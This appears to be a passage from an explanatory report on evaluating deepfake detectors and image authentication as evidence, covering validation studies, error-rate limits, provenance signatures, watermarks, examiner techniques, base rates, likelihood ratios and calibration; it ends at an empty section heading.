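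| First sort of a police seizure | Which files people examine first, and which to leave | Hours or days, less if a child may be in danger | The detector's error rates on similar material, especially how often it calls genuine photographs fake |
| Identifying a victim | Whether there is a real child to find, and which details to follow up | As fast as possible | A reliable map of what is genuine and what is not; the original file |
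| Criminal case file | Whether to charge, and what to give the defence | Weeks or months | The exact file, software version, settings and all results, including conflicting ones, so that another expert can repeat the work |
| Opening an account | Accept, refuse or ask for more proof | Minutes for most applicants | Error rates; a second way to prove identity; a faithful reason where the law requires one |
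| Suspicious-activity report | Whether to report, and what to write | Generally 30 days | Specific facts about the video, the device and the account, with the detector's flag as one of them |
| Large payment | Send, hold or stop | Minutes; up to 72 extra hours for a suspicious payment in Britain | Confirmation from the supposed sender over a separate, trusted channel |
| Insurance claim | Pay, investigate or reject | Days or weeks | What someone altered and whether it affects the amount owed; an inspection or original photographs |

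## The case for measured accuracy over explanation

A detector's error rates are more useful than its reasons to a police officer sorting files on a seized computer. People who put measured accuracy first think this is true in far more settings, as long as testers have shown that the tool rarely errs on files like the one in dispute. They ask for a validation study, which tests the tool on files that the testers know to be real or fake.

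### Why a track record might be enough

People rely on many results they cannot explain. In *From understanding to justifying*, Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 75% chance of rain. That person needs to know that the weather service is reliable, but not how it processes its data. Durán and colleagues, three of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, apply this reasoning to the neural networks that compare faces and voices in criminal cases. In their view, an expert who cannot explain a network's output may still be justified in believing it.

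The comparison with weather forecasting is imperfect. Meteorologists understand the physics behind a forecast even if the public does not, while a detector's makers often cannot say what drove a verdict. People also find out the next day if a forecast was wrong, but they may never find out that a verdict on a disputed video was wrong. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), describes how a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. That figure assumed that the FBI had discovered every mistake. A vendor who cites years of use without complaints makes the same assumption, so the case for accuracy depends on tests with known answers.

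A second argument is that a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Babic and Cohen (2023) call after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design". The law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin are prominent critics of opaque AI, so their evidence here carries extra weight. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they report that explanations of image classifiers often look the same whether the classifier was right or wrong, because the explanations only highlight edges.

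A detector's errors are also easier to score than its explanations. Two laboratories that run the same detector on the same 1,000 files should count the same mistakes. To score a written explanation, someone has to decide whether "inconsistent lighting on the left cheek" describes a real flaw, and a second person may disagree.

But a count can mislead if the files behind it are poorly chosen. Durán and colleagues discuss a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who reported that a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with 89.5% accuracy. The criminals' photographs came from law-enforcement authorities and the others from the web, so the network may have learned to recognise the source of a photograph. An explanation that highlighted the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose would not have made it any more plausible that faces reveal criminality.

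### What a validation study must contain

PCAST wrote its criteria for methods that compare two samples, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, but most of the criteria also apply to deepfake detectors.

The testers need to be independent, with no stake in the result. PCAST also wants them to fix the design before they see any results and to share their data, and it wants separate groups to repeat the work. A vendor's own figure of 99% accuracy meets none of these conditions by itself. Garrett (2024), in *AI and Rule 702*, also calls for independent testing, with realistic materials, of every AI system used in criminal cases.

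They also need to know whether each file is real or fake. The safest way is to make the fakes themselves, and to film the genuine videos or get them from the people who filmed them. Photographs collected from the web are riskier. If 2% of the "genuine" pictures in a test were really AI-generated, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 2%. Whoever runs the tool should not know which files are fake, especially if that person can adjust its settings.

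The test files have to resemble the one in dispute, because an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of file. Suppose that 95% of the genuine videos in a test are original files and 5% have passed through a messaging app. If the detector flags 0.5% of the originals and 10% of the forwarded copies, its overall false positive rate is just under 1%. For an investigator with a forwarded video, the relevant rate is 10%.

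Durán and colleagues describe an existing procedure for this in forensic voice comparison. The examiner selects recordings of known speakers that match the conditions of the case, such as the language, background noise and type of microphone, then uses some to calibrate the software and the rest to measure how well it performs. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025), which covers an international standard, also favours methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. For a disputed video, an examiner could collect genuine clips from the same phone model and app, make fakes from some of them, and run them all through the detector. The examiner would still have to decide which conditions matter, which Durán and colleagues consider the most important subjective judgement left to the expert. Overlooking a condition can make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

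The study must test the same version of the tool that produced the verdict, with the same network weights, threshold and any steps that resize or convert the file. Changing the threshold alone can multiply a detector's false alarms, as it did for UnivFD.

Finally, the study has to report abstentions, the files on which the tool gave no answer. PCAST imagines a method that returns 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Its makers could advertise a false positive rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. PCAST therefore wants courts to hear the rate among conclusive results. Forensic scientists still disagree about how to count inconclusive ones, as Biedermann discusses in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*. Publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, separately for genuine and fake files, would let readers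 calculate the rate they need. It would also help to know which files caused the abstentions, because if a tool gives no answer on most noisy recordings, its error rate mainly describes its performance on clean ones.

### What a perfect score proves

A small test can produce a perfect score by luck. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent genuine files without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

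(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%. The table gives the exact limits and shows how much a single false alarm changes them.

| Genuine files tested | Upper limit on the false positive rate if the detector flags none | Upper limit if it flags one |
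|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

So Hive and Sightengine, which both scored perfectly on NewsGuard's 15 genuine photographs, could still have false positive rates as high as 18%. PCAST says the rate should certainly be below 5% for a method to count as reliable, and perhaps much lower. To show that its rate is below 5%, a detector would have to correctly label at least 59 genuine files in a row. PCAST wants juries to hear the upper limit of the rate because "no errors in 100 tests" sounds like a rate of zero when the rate could be 3%.

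The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one interview are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever misleads the detector in the first frame will probably mislead it in the rest. The formula also covers only sampling error, so a detector that correctly classifies 3,000 studio portraits could still fail on a dark video from a moving car.

### The dispute over glass boxes

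PCAST mainly criticised human judgement, arguing that an examiner's experience could not substitute for measured error rates. It described judgement as itself a kind of black box, which researchers could assess only by testing examiners on samples with known answers. It cited an FBI study with 169 fingerprint examiners and 744 pairs of prints as a good example of such testing. It found only one properly designed study of matching bullets to guns, which estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46. PCAST did not think one study was enough. It also wanted forensic science to move towards objective methods with precisely defined steps. PCAST made a strong case that error rates are necessary, but wrote much less about whether they are sufficient.

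*The opacity myth* (Morrison, Basu and colleagues, 2022) responds to an interview study that described machine-learning methods as often "black boxes" even to their developers. Morrison and colleagues, who develop forensic software, reject that description of their own systems. They also argue that judges and jurors don't need to understand the methods, only to know whether someone has tested the system under conditions close enough to those of the case, and whether it performed well enough. A draft US rule on machine-generated evidence would similarly let validation substitute for explanation.

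Commercial software can conceal its assumptions and limits, and the defence lawyers in that interview study, Swofford and Champod's *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (2022), feared that analysts would use it on unsuitable evidence. Good validation reports would address some of this concern, provided that vendors allow independent tests and publish the failures.

In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) and a longer 2024 article, Garrett and Rudin argue that courts don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. They argue for "glass box" AI, meaning models whose steps a person can follow. Their best evidence that such models are no less accurate comes from predictions of reoffending, where simple models that use facts such as age and criminal record do as well as complex ones. Deepfake detectors, however, work on images and sound, and Garrett and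 Rudin concede that neural networks are currently the best technique for those.

Some neural networks are designed to show how they reach a decision. In 2019, computer scientists tested one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, and found it as accurate as its black-box counterparts. A birdwatcher can see why a bright red cap suggests a red-bellied woodpecker. It isn't clear that the approach would help as much with deepfakes. The detector in Cozzolino and colleagues' study relied on irregularities that people can't see, so showing someone two similar patches might explain very little. Babic and Cohen also think interpretable models can involve a real loss of performance.

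Garrett and Rudin make a stronger case when they argue that secrecy hides mistakes. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. In one case, prosecutors wanted to tell jurors that a mixture was 972,000 times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, experts found serious flaws and the office stopped using the program. In Broward County, Florida, officials apparently spent years assessing defendants before trial with a score designed for parole decisions. Even an excellent validation study of the parole score would not have caught that mistake. A police officer could make a similar mistake by giving a detector a screenshot instead of the original file.

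These cases are better evidence for disclosure and good records than for interpretable models. As Garrett and Rudin acknowledge, the New York program was ordinary code that the city refused to release. The Florida mistake was about which score officials used.

Garrett and Rudin's argument also does little to support adding explanations to current detectors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) had already urged developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She and Garrett say that after-the-fact explanations tend to be wrong in difficult cases, where people need them most, and that even wrong ones can lend authority to a black box. Many of the heatmaps and written rationales that deepfake tools offer are after-the-fact explanations. Garrett and Rudin accept that a government might justify using a black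 box in specific situations if it has a compelling interest and detailed evidence of the system's performance. If a neural network remains the best way to detect a certain kind of fake, using it under that exception would depend on validation.

More recently, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators should make validation central because it is more practical than explainability in high-stakes settings. Durán and colleagues want a good score to be backed by scientific grounds for thinking the task possible and by scrutiny from other experts. They think face and voice comparison meets these conditions, partly because everyone knows that faces and voices identify people. Deepfake detection has a weaker foundation because there is no guarantee that next year's generators will leave traces as current ones do.

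### Retesting when the fakes change

The main objection to relying on measured accuracy is that detectors often lose accuracy on unfamiliar generators. By the time a study is published, forgers may be using a generator that it did not include.

A new generator changes how many fakes a detector catches, but not how many genuine files it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine files, but catches only 20% of fakes from a new generator. The false positive rate stays at 1%, because the genuine files have not changed. A fake from the new generator is still 20 times as likely as a genuine file to be labeled "fake", so a "fake" label remains useful evidence. But the detector now labels 80% of the new fakes "real", along with 99% of genuine files, so a "real" label is almost no evidence that a file is genuine. The objection is therefore much more serious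 for an editor who wants to clear a video than for a prosecutor who wants to show that one is fake.

Retraining a detector to catch new fakes creates a serious problem for the prosecutor too. It can change which genuine files the detector flags, so the old false positive rate no longer applies. Keeping the tested version preserves the evidence for its error rates, but that version will miss more fakes.

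US law offers a precedent for regular retesting. The First Step Act of 2018 required annual validation of a tool that assesses federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, and in a later revalidation report its developers disclosed design errors. Garrett and Rudin think a glass box could have avoided such errors, but the episode also shows the value of requiring developers to recheck their work. Annual tests would be too infrequent for deepfake detectors. Each new version and each change of threshold would need a new test on genuine files, including files from new phones and apps. To show a false positive rate of no more than about 1% in each of 12 kinds of recording, a detector would have to classify 300 genuine files of each kind, 3,600 in total, without a mistake.

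Each important new generator would need a test as well. A small test can reveal a sharp drop in accuracy. If a detector that used to catch 80% of fakes catches only six of the first 30 from a new generator, users need a warning straight away. Confirming that a detector still works takes longer, because one that catches all 30 could still miss almost 10% of that generator's output. The testers would have to keep their files secret so that vendors could not train on them, and they would have to date each result and list the generators it covered. Somebody other than the vendors would have to control the testing, even if the vendors paid for it.

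Vendors would also have to keep old versions working. If a detector flagged a video in March and the case came to trial in November, an expert could test the March version on generators that were available in March but missing from the original study. A court can wait for that test, but a newsroom with half an hour to decide has to use existing results, and the newest generators are the most likely to be missing from them.

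## The case for checking a file's origin and context first

An editor can ask who filmed a video, and on what device, without knowing which generator might have made it. Supporters of checking a file's origin first see this as the main advantage over using a detector. Tests of detectors lag behind the newest generators, and an explanation doesn't solve that problem, because it points to traces that the next generator may not leave. These supporters would rather rely on provenance, witnesses, the original device and independent records of the same event, which would still be useful even if fakes became perfect.

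### Why the traces may run out

Developers train generators to imitate genuine files, so they reduce the statistical differences that detectors depend on even if they have no wish to deceive anyone. The remaining difference limits every detector, including those that nobody has invented yet:

catch rate − false positive rate ≤ D

The total variation distance, D, measures how much fakes as a group differ from genuine files. It is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If D fell to 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine files could correctly flag at most 11% of fakes. A messaging app that compresses both kinds of file in the same way can lower D but cannot raise it. Explanations such as heatmaps have the same limit because they can only mark differences that remain in the files.

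On public tests, D is still far above 0.1. The detector that Lee and colleagues built caught 80.1% of the fakes in AIGIBench and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the photographs, so D was at least 0.79 for those files. Part of that gap may come from how the test set was assembled, given how much file formats alone affected the detectors that Xu and colleagues studied. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) write in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* that forgery detectors often reach 92% to 99% accuracy on standard datasets but do poorly on unfamiliar manipulations and pictures from social media. A forensic practitioner's white paper, announced in April in ronin4n6labs' *New White Paper* (2026), concluded that methods of detecting AI-generated video do not yet meet the standards for forensic use.

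"I feel like I'm going blind," said Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and perhaps the best-known expert in digital forensics, in a *New York Times* profile of June 2026. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which summarises the profile, reports that his research has found that most people can no longer tell real photos, videos or voices from AI creations, and that he has started to fail his own tests. But he told his students that he remained confident in his abilities when he had time for an investigation. He also worried about speed, because an average social media post gets half its attention within 90 seconds and "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". His doubts are therefore a strong reason not to rely on judging by eye, but a much weaker reason to distrust a full forensic examination.

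In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta, which both make image generators, warned US federal judges about deepfakes as the judges considered a change to the rules of evidence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that both companies said deepfakes could challenge the courts, and that OpenAI thought courts might have no reliable way to spot them. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 (1.6%) had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, but the figure doesn't count fakes that nobody challenged.

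### The original device and independent records

*Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024), from SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, defines authentication as substantiating that data accurately represents what it purports to be. An examiner therefore needs a claim to test, such as "this is the station entrance on 3 May, filmed on my phone". A genuine video of the same entrance from another year would fail that test, even though a detector could correctly label it real. Most of the false claims about the Iran war that AFP debunked involved no AI, so this kind of failure is common.

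The best way to test such a claim is to go back to the device. In July 2025 *Wired* found from metadata that someone had edited a security video released by the US Justice Department from the jail where Jeffrey Epstein died. Farid noticed that the video's aspect ratio changed partway through. PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025) quotes his advice to a lawyer who wanted to use such a file in court: "Go back to the source," by which he meant a direct export from the original system. The editing did not prove a conspiracy, since someone may only have converted the footage to another format. A deepfake detector could have correctly labelled every frame genuine without showing whether any footage was missing.

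Other records, such as someone else's photographs of the same scene, can confirm an event without access to the device, as they did for Netanyahu's café video and Erfan Kouchari's pictures. But they help only if they are independent. Ten accounts reposting one clip provide no more evidence than the clip itself, and a forger can generate a second "angle" and post it under another name. An investigator therefore has to trace each recording to its source separately.

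### How signed provenance records work

A signed provenance record is meant to attach this history to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA to take the picture of the minister at a private dinner. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. It computes a hash of the image data, a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered a single pixel. It bundles the statements and the hash into a claim, which it signs with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Finally, it adds a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is, and saves the record inside the file.

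The picture editor's software computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one, uses the matching public key to check the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If the photographer had cropped the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program would have added a second signed record that described the crop and included the first. The editor could then trace the picture back to the camera.

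If all the checks succeed, the editor knows that nobody has changed the file since the last signature and which company's product signed it, but not whether the dinner took place. Someone could have photographed an image on a high-quality screen, or hired an actor who looks like the minister. SWGDE notes that file examination in general has this limit, since a camera original can show a scripted scene.

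Records are often missing for innocent reasons. Many cameras and phones do not create them, screenshots do not keep them, and social networks and messaging apps commonly remove them. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs, and no fakes, reach a newsroom with a valid record from a camera. A missing record is then only 1.02 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph (100% against 98%), so it is almost no evidence of a fake. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived with a record, a missing one would be ten times as likely for a fake. But the other 10% would include photographs by people with old phones and by witnesses who removed the record for their own safety.

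A forger who alters a signed photograph can delete its signed record of origin instead of leaving one that no longer matches. Forging a valid record is harder but possible. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he used that picture in a multiple exposure. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of owners who had done nothing wrong.

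### How watermarks work

A watermark is a signal in an image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. In Google's SynthID, one neural network makes tiny changes across the picture that form a pattern, and another looks for that pattern. Developers of such systems train both networks on cropped, resized and compressed copies so that the second can still detect the pattern after these common edits.

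On 7 October 2026, Google opened a public website for checking pictures and videos. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that the site recognises only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A file without a watermark could therefore still have come from any other generator. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually switch off its watermark, and running a marked picture through a second generator can weaken the watermark. A forger who plans ahead will probably choose a tool that doesn't add one.

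A watermark does not show how much an AI tool changed an image, as Ro Khanna's football photograph demonstrated. Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by asking an AI editor for a trivial change and posting the marked copy. Watermark readers can also make mistakes, as Full Fact's investigation of Google's reader suggested.

Explaining the result can introduce another error. Novak's article includes a picture of the politicians Ken Paxton and Donald Trump with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. The whole picture was made with Google's Gemini, but Gemini's answer about it was that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men.

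### What a human examiner does

Most disputed files have neither a signed record nor a watermark, so the examiner has to reconstruct what she can of the file's history. She first makes a working copy and compares its hash with the original's. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact, but as Geradts and colleagues point out, they prove nothing about the content, so the original could still be a forgery.

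The next step is to check the file's structure. Cameras, phones and apps arrange the parts of a file in characteristic ways and use their own compression settings. If someone says that a video came straight from a certain phone, the examiner can record test clips on the same model and compare them. Magnet Forensics' *Discover the truth behind digital evidence* describes how the company's commercial tool, Magnet Verify, matches a file to a library of known encodings to identify the camera model or software. Checking structure also works on generated video, because it does not depend on the pixels. But a fake sent through a messaging app will have the same structure as a genuine video forwarded through that app.

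Compression traces can show that parts of a picture have different histories. To save a JPEG, software divides the picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the first save uses a step of 5 and the second a step of 3. The first save leaves values of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the second turns these into 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 are missing, though in real files they may only be rare. If someone pastes in a region after the first save and before the second, that region usually lacks these gaps. A wholly generated picture has no pasted region to find, but signs of a second save would still contradict a claim that it came straight from a camera.

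Camera noise can connect a picture to a particular device. Each pixel in a sensor responds to light slightly differently, and these differences form a fixed pattern:

I = S(1 + K) + n

Here I is the recorded brightness, S the light from the scene, K the pixel's fixed deviation and n random noise. The examiner takes many pictures with the camera, filters out their scenes and averages what remains, which largely cancels the random noise and leaves K. She then filters the disputed picture the same way and measures how well the two patterns correlate.

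Geradts and colleagues no longer consider this method a universal "gold standard". Heavy processing in phones can leave similar patterns in pictures from different phones of the same model, causing false matches. Video stabilisation shifts and warps each frame, so the pattern no longer lines up. They also cite a 2024 study by Flenner and Farid that found about one false match in 200 comparisons with underexposed pictures. At that rate, comparing an underexposed picture with 1,000 unrelated cameras would produce about five false matches. A wholly generated picture should not match any camera, but many genuine pictures also fail to match after resizing. A forger with enough photographs from a camera can also estimate its pattern and add it to a fake.

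Shadows and perspective depend on the scene, not the file. If the sun is the only light, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it must lead to the sun's position in the picture plane. Lines from several objects should therefore meet at one point. The images of parallel edges, such as the two sides of a straight road, should also meet at a single vanishing point. Neither older editing programs nor image generators have to get this geometry right, and generators learn from pictures without necessarily calculating it. Anyone with a ruler can check the geometry if the picture has clear shadows or straight edges, though future generators may make fewer mistakes.

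Amped Software's *Deepfake Forensics Is Much More Than Deepfake Detection!*, which promotes the company's own examination software, says shadow analysis works well on AI-generated pictures. It also shows how several findings can support each other. Amped put a generated face on one of two people in a selfie, and its detector labelled that face AI-generated with 84% confidence, which the company considered too low for testimony. A separate test showed that the face had a different compression history from the rest of the picture, and the metadata listed GIMP, an image-editing program. Amped would testify on the compression finding unless someone found another technical reason for the difference. This was an easy case, because a careful forger would have removed the program's name and might have shrunk and resaved the picture to hide the compression history.

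| Step | Photograph with an AI-edited region | Wholly generated picture or video | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File structure and metadata | Often reveals the editing program | Can disprove a claim that a certain camera made the file | Forwarding, conversion, copied metadata |
| Compression history | Can locate the edited region | Can reveal a second save, but there is no pasted region to find | Resizing, strong recompression |
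| Camera noise | The pattern may be missing from the edited region | No camera should match, but a failed match proves little | Phone processing, stabilisation, dark pictures, resizing |
| Shadows and perspective | Can expose an added object | Works if the generator got the geometry wrong | Too few shadows or straight edges |
| Original device and independent records | Can supply the unedited original | Can show that the event did not happen as claimed | No known source, staged scenes, dishonest witnesses |

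The examiner finally gives an opinion on a specific question. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft US standard, distinguishes between authenticating a picture's content and its source, so she may be able to answer only one of those questions. If the client also wants a clearer face or number plate, she should leave the sharpening until last, because AI sharpening tools can erase the traces that authentication depends on. Geradts and colleagues describe one such tool for faces that increased a face-recognition system's errors.

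### Magnet's test of examiners against software

An examiner's opinion still depends on her judgement, and PCAST wanted measured error rates for this kind of judgement. A study in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* provides a few numbers. Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026), a press release from Magnet, describes the study's design. Researchers chose 14 video files whose true status they knew, including camera originals, edited files, social media videos, AI-generated videos and files designed to be difficult. Twenty trained examiners assessed each file. The researchers then compared the examiners' opinions with the conclusions of a system in Magnet Verify that automatically interprets authentication test results.

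Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* summarises the result as "22% better than a human" but does not give the accuracy of the system or the human examiners. If the figure means percentage points, the difference is about three of the 14 files. If it is relative, a system that got 12 files right (86%) would be 22% better than examiners who averaged 70%.

Twenty examiners judging 14 files gave 280 opinions, but the software gave only 14. Even if all 14 were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. Its false positive rate could be even higher, because only some of the files were genuine. The study is therefore stronger evidence that trained examiners sometimes misinterpret test results than that the software rarely does. It also tested only the interpretation of authentication data, not whether anyone could trace a video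 to its source.

The company that sells the software also announced the study. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences conference programme lists Brandon Epstein and Bertram Lyons as speakers for a talk with almost the same title as the study. Epstein works for Magnet and chairs SWGDE, and he co-founded Medex Forensics, which Magnet later bought, according to Forensic Focus. Peer review helps check the study's methods, but it doesn't make the test independent in PCAST's sense.

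### Files without a history

Defenders of content examination reply that most disputed files arrive without a usable history. People who leak recordings, and witnesses who film soldiers or police, may have good reason to hide where the files came from. If investigators required a signed record or a named source, they would have to set aside much of the evidence of abuses unexamined, including the leaked Cambodian recording. In such cases, investigators can get evidence from the file itself only by examining its content and structure.

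Origin checks can also be too slow. A newsroom with 30 minutes may find the person who posted a video but not the person who filmed it. A detector returns a result in seconds, and even an unreliable one can help an editor decide which of 50 clips to investigate first.

Even a file with a stated origin needs examination, because people lie about where they got things. If a witness says that a video came straight from his phone, its file structure may show otherwise. The case for checking origin first is therefore strongest where someone can reach a source that the forger does not control. A court may be able to order a party to hand over a phone, and a bank can call a customer's known number. But when a picture is found on a seized computer, the suspect may be the only person who knows where it came from.

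## Whether a detector's score can be read as a probability

When nobody can trace a file to its source, a detector's score may be the main evidence about it. Some companies present the score as a probability, as Hive did with its 96.9% score for Netanyahu's café video. A score of "97% fake" means a 97% chance that a file is fake only if about 97 of every 100 files with that score are fake, and this can't be checked from a single file.

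### A million identity checks

Suppose a bank runs a million selfie videos through a detector, and 0.1% of them are fake. If the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos, it will flag 950 of the 1,000 fakes and 19,980 of the 999,000 genuine videos. Only 950 of its 20,930 alarms, or about 4.5%, will be correct. If the bank treated every alarm as fraud, it would turn away about 21 honest customers for each fraudster it stopped.

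A fact-checking desk that receives only suspicious videos might find that half are fake. In a million such videos, the same detector would flag 475,000 fakes and 10,000 genuine videos, so about 98% of the videos it flagged would be fake. The table shows how the reliability of both labels changes with the base rate, the share of fakes among the files.

| Share of fakes among the files | "Fake" labels that are right | "Real" labels that are wrong |
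|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 98% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 31% |

A stricter threshold makes the bank's alarms more reliable. If it lowered the false positive rate to 0.1% and still caught 80% of fakes, 44% of the alarms would be right, but 200 fraudsters would get through instead of 50.

The bank also has to estimate its base rate, which is difficult when fakes are rare. Counting alarms and subtracting the expected false ones is unreliable, because a small error in the assumed false positive rate can account for all the apparent fakes. Here 2.093% of all videos trigger an alarm, and a false positive rate of 2.093% instead of 2% would produce the same number of alarms with no fakes. The bank would instead have to investigate a random sample of customers thoroughly, and at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about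 one fake.

### Likelihood ratios and the court's share of the work

The bank's detector raises an alarm for 95% of fakes and 2% of genuine videos. An alarm is therefore 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely if the video is fake as if it is genuine. This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence and does not depend on the base rate.

Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the chance that the video is fake. Odds are the number of fakes divided by the number of genuine files, and among the bank's alarms they are:

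950 / 19,980 = (0.95 × 1,000) / (0.02 × 999,000) = 47.5 × (1 / 999)

In general:

odds after the finding = likelihood ratio × odds before the finding

For the bank, a "fake" label raises the odds of a fake from 1:999 to about 1:21, which is the same 4.5% probability as before. For the fact-checkers, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 47.5:1, or about 98%. A "real" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05, so it divides the odds by about 20.

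*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces the use of this rule in forensic science to groundwork by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1977. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the expert's finding. The prior depends on matters outside the expert's field, such as whether a witness is credible or who had a motive to forge a video. The same fact could also count twice against a suspect if an examiner raised her figure because he had forged videos before, and the jury heard about those forgeries too.

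The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European network of forensic institutes, tells examiners to report how probable their findings are under each side's account, not how probable each account is given the findings. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy, as when a prosecutor argues that because a detector flags only 2% of genuine videos, a flagged video is 98% certain to be fake. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had already adopted likelihood ratios when the guideline appeared, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

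ENFSI also requires at least two competing accounts, and the ratio can change enormously depending on which accounts are compared. Hive's score for the café video might strongly support "AI made this video" over "this video came straight from a camera". The same score might barely support the first account over "someone filmed Netanyahu and then blurred the background with an AI filter", because a detector that reacts to such filters would give a high score in either case.

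An examiner can also calculate a likelihood ratio for a particular score, which preserves more information than the label does. Suppose tests on equal numbers of fake and genuine files showed that 97% of files scored 0.97 were fake. The likelihood ratio of that score is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. If the bank's detector gave a customer's video the same score, the chance that the video was fake would be only about 3%, even though the score was accurate in the tests, because fakes are much rarer among the bank's videos.

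Some statisticians doubt that such a ratio has a single correct value. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) points out that examiners never know the true distributions of their findings and must estimate them from data and models, which can give substantially different results. If a detector gave a score of about 0.97 to 30 of 1,000 fakes in a test and to only one of 1,000 genuine files, the ratio would be 30, but one more genuine file with that score would halve it. The paper does not reject likelihood ratios but calls for evidence that each system for producing them works. A court should also hear which files and assumptions produced the number.

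A ratio also applies to only one question. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), a practising Czech voice examiner compared 20 recordings with genuine speech by the same people. This routine comparison gives a likelihood ratio for "same speaker" against "different speaker". Four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of four complete clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, received 32.7 and 14.9, within the same range. The examiner did not report either as possibly synthetic, despite knowing that the set included synthetic speech. One examiner and four speakers are too few to show how often this happens, but a good clone should produce a high ratio because it is made to sound like the same speaker.

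### How to measure calibration

A detector's score can support a likelihood ratio only if somebody has compared its scores with how often the files given those scores are fake. The detector is calibrated if the two agree, so that about 80% of files scored 0.8 are fake. The formula that turns a detector's weighted sum into a score keeps the score between 0 and 1 but doesn't ensure calibration. Training typically pushes the scores of fakes towards 1 and those of genuine files towards 0, so a detector that separates its training files almost perfectly can learn to give extreme scores to files it has no good basis for judging.

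The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort files into groups with similar scores, compare the average score in each group with the share of fakes, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × | share of fakes in group m − average score in group m |

Here n_m is the number of files in group m and N is the total. Suppose 500 files have an average score of 0.9 but only 70% are fake, and another 500 have an average score of 0.2 but only 10% are fake. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) uses a version of the formula to compare people's confidence about deepfake videos with how often they are right.

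A detector with a low ECE must also separate fakes from genuine files to be useful, and AUC measures how well it does so. If one in 1,000 of the bank's videos were fake, software that gave every video a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would never catch a fake.

Developers can correct a poorly calibrated score with a calibrator, a function they fit on files with known labels. In the example above, it would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.1. The correction works as long as new files resemble the ones the developers used.

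### Unfamiliar generators, faces and languages

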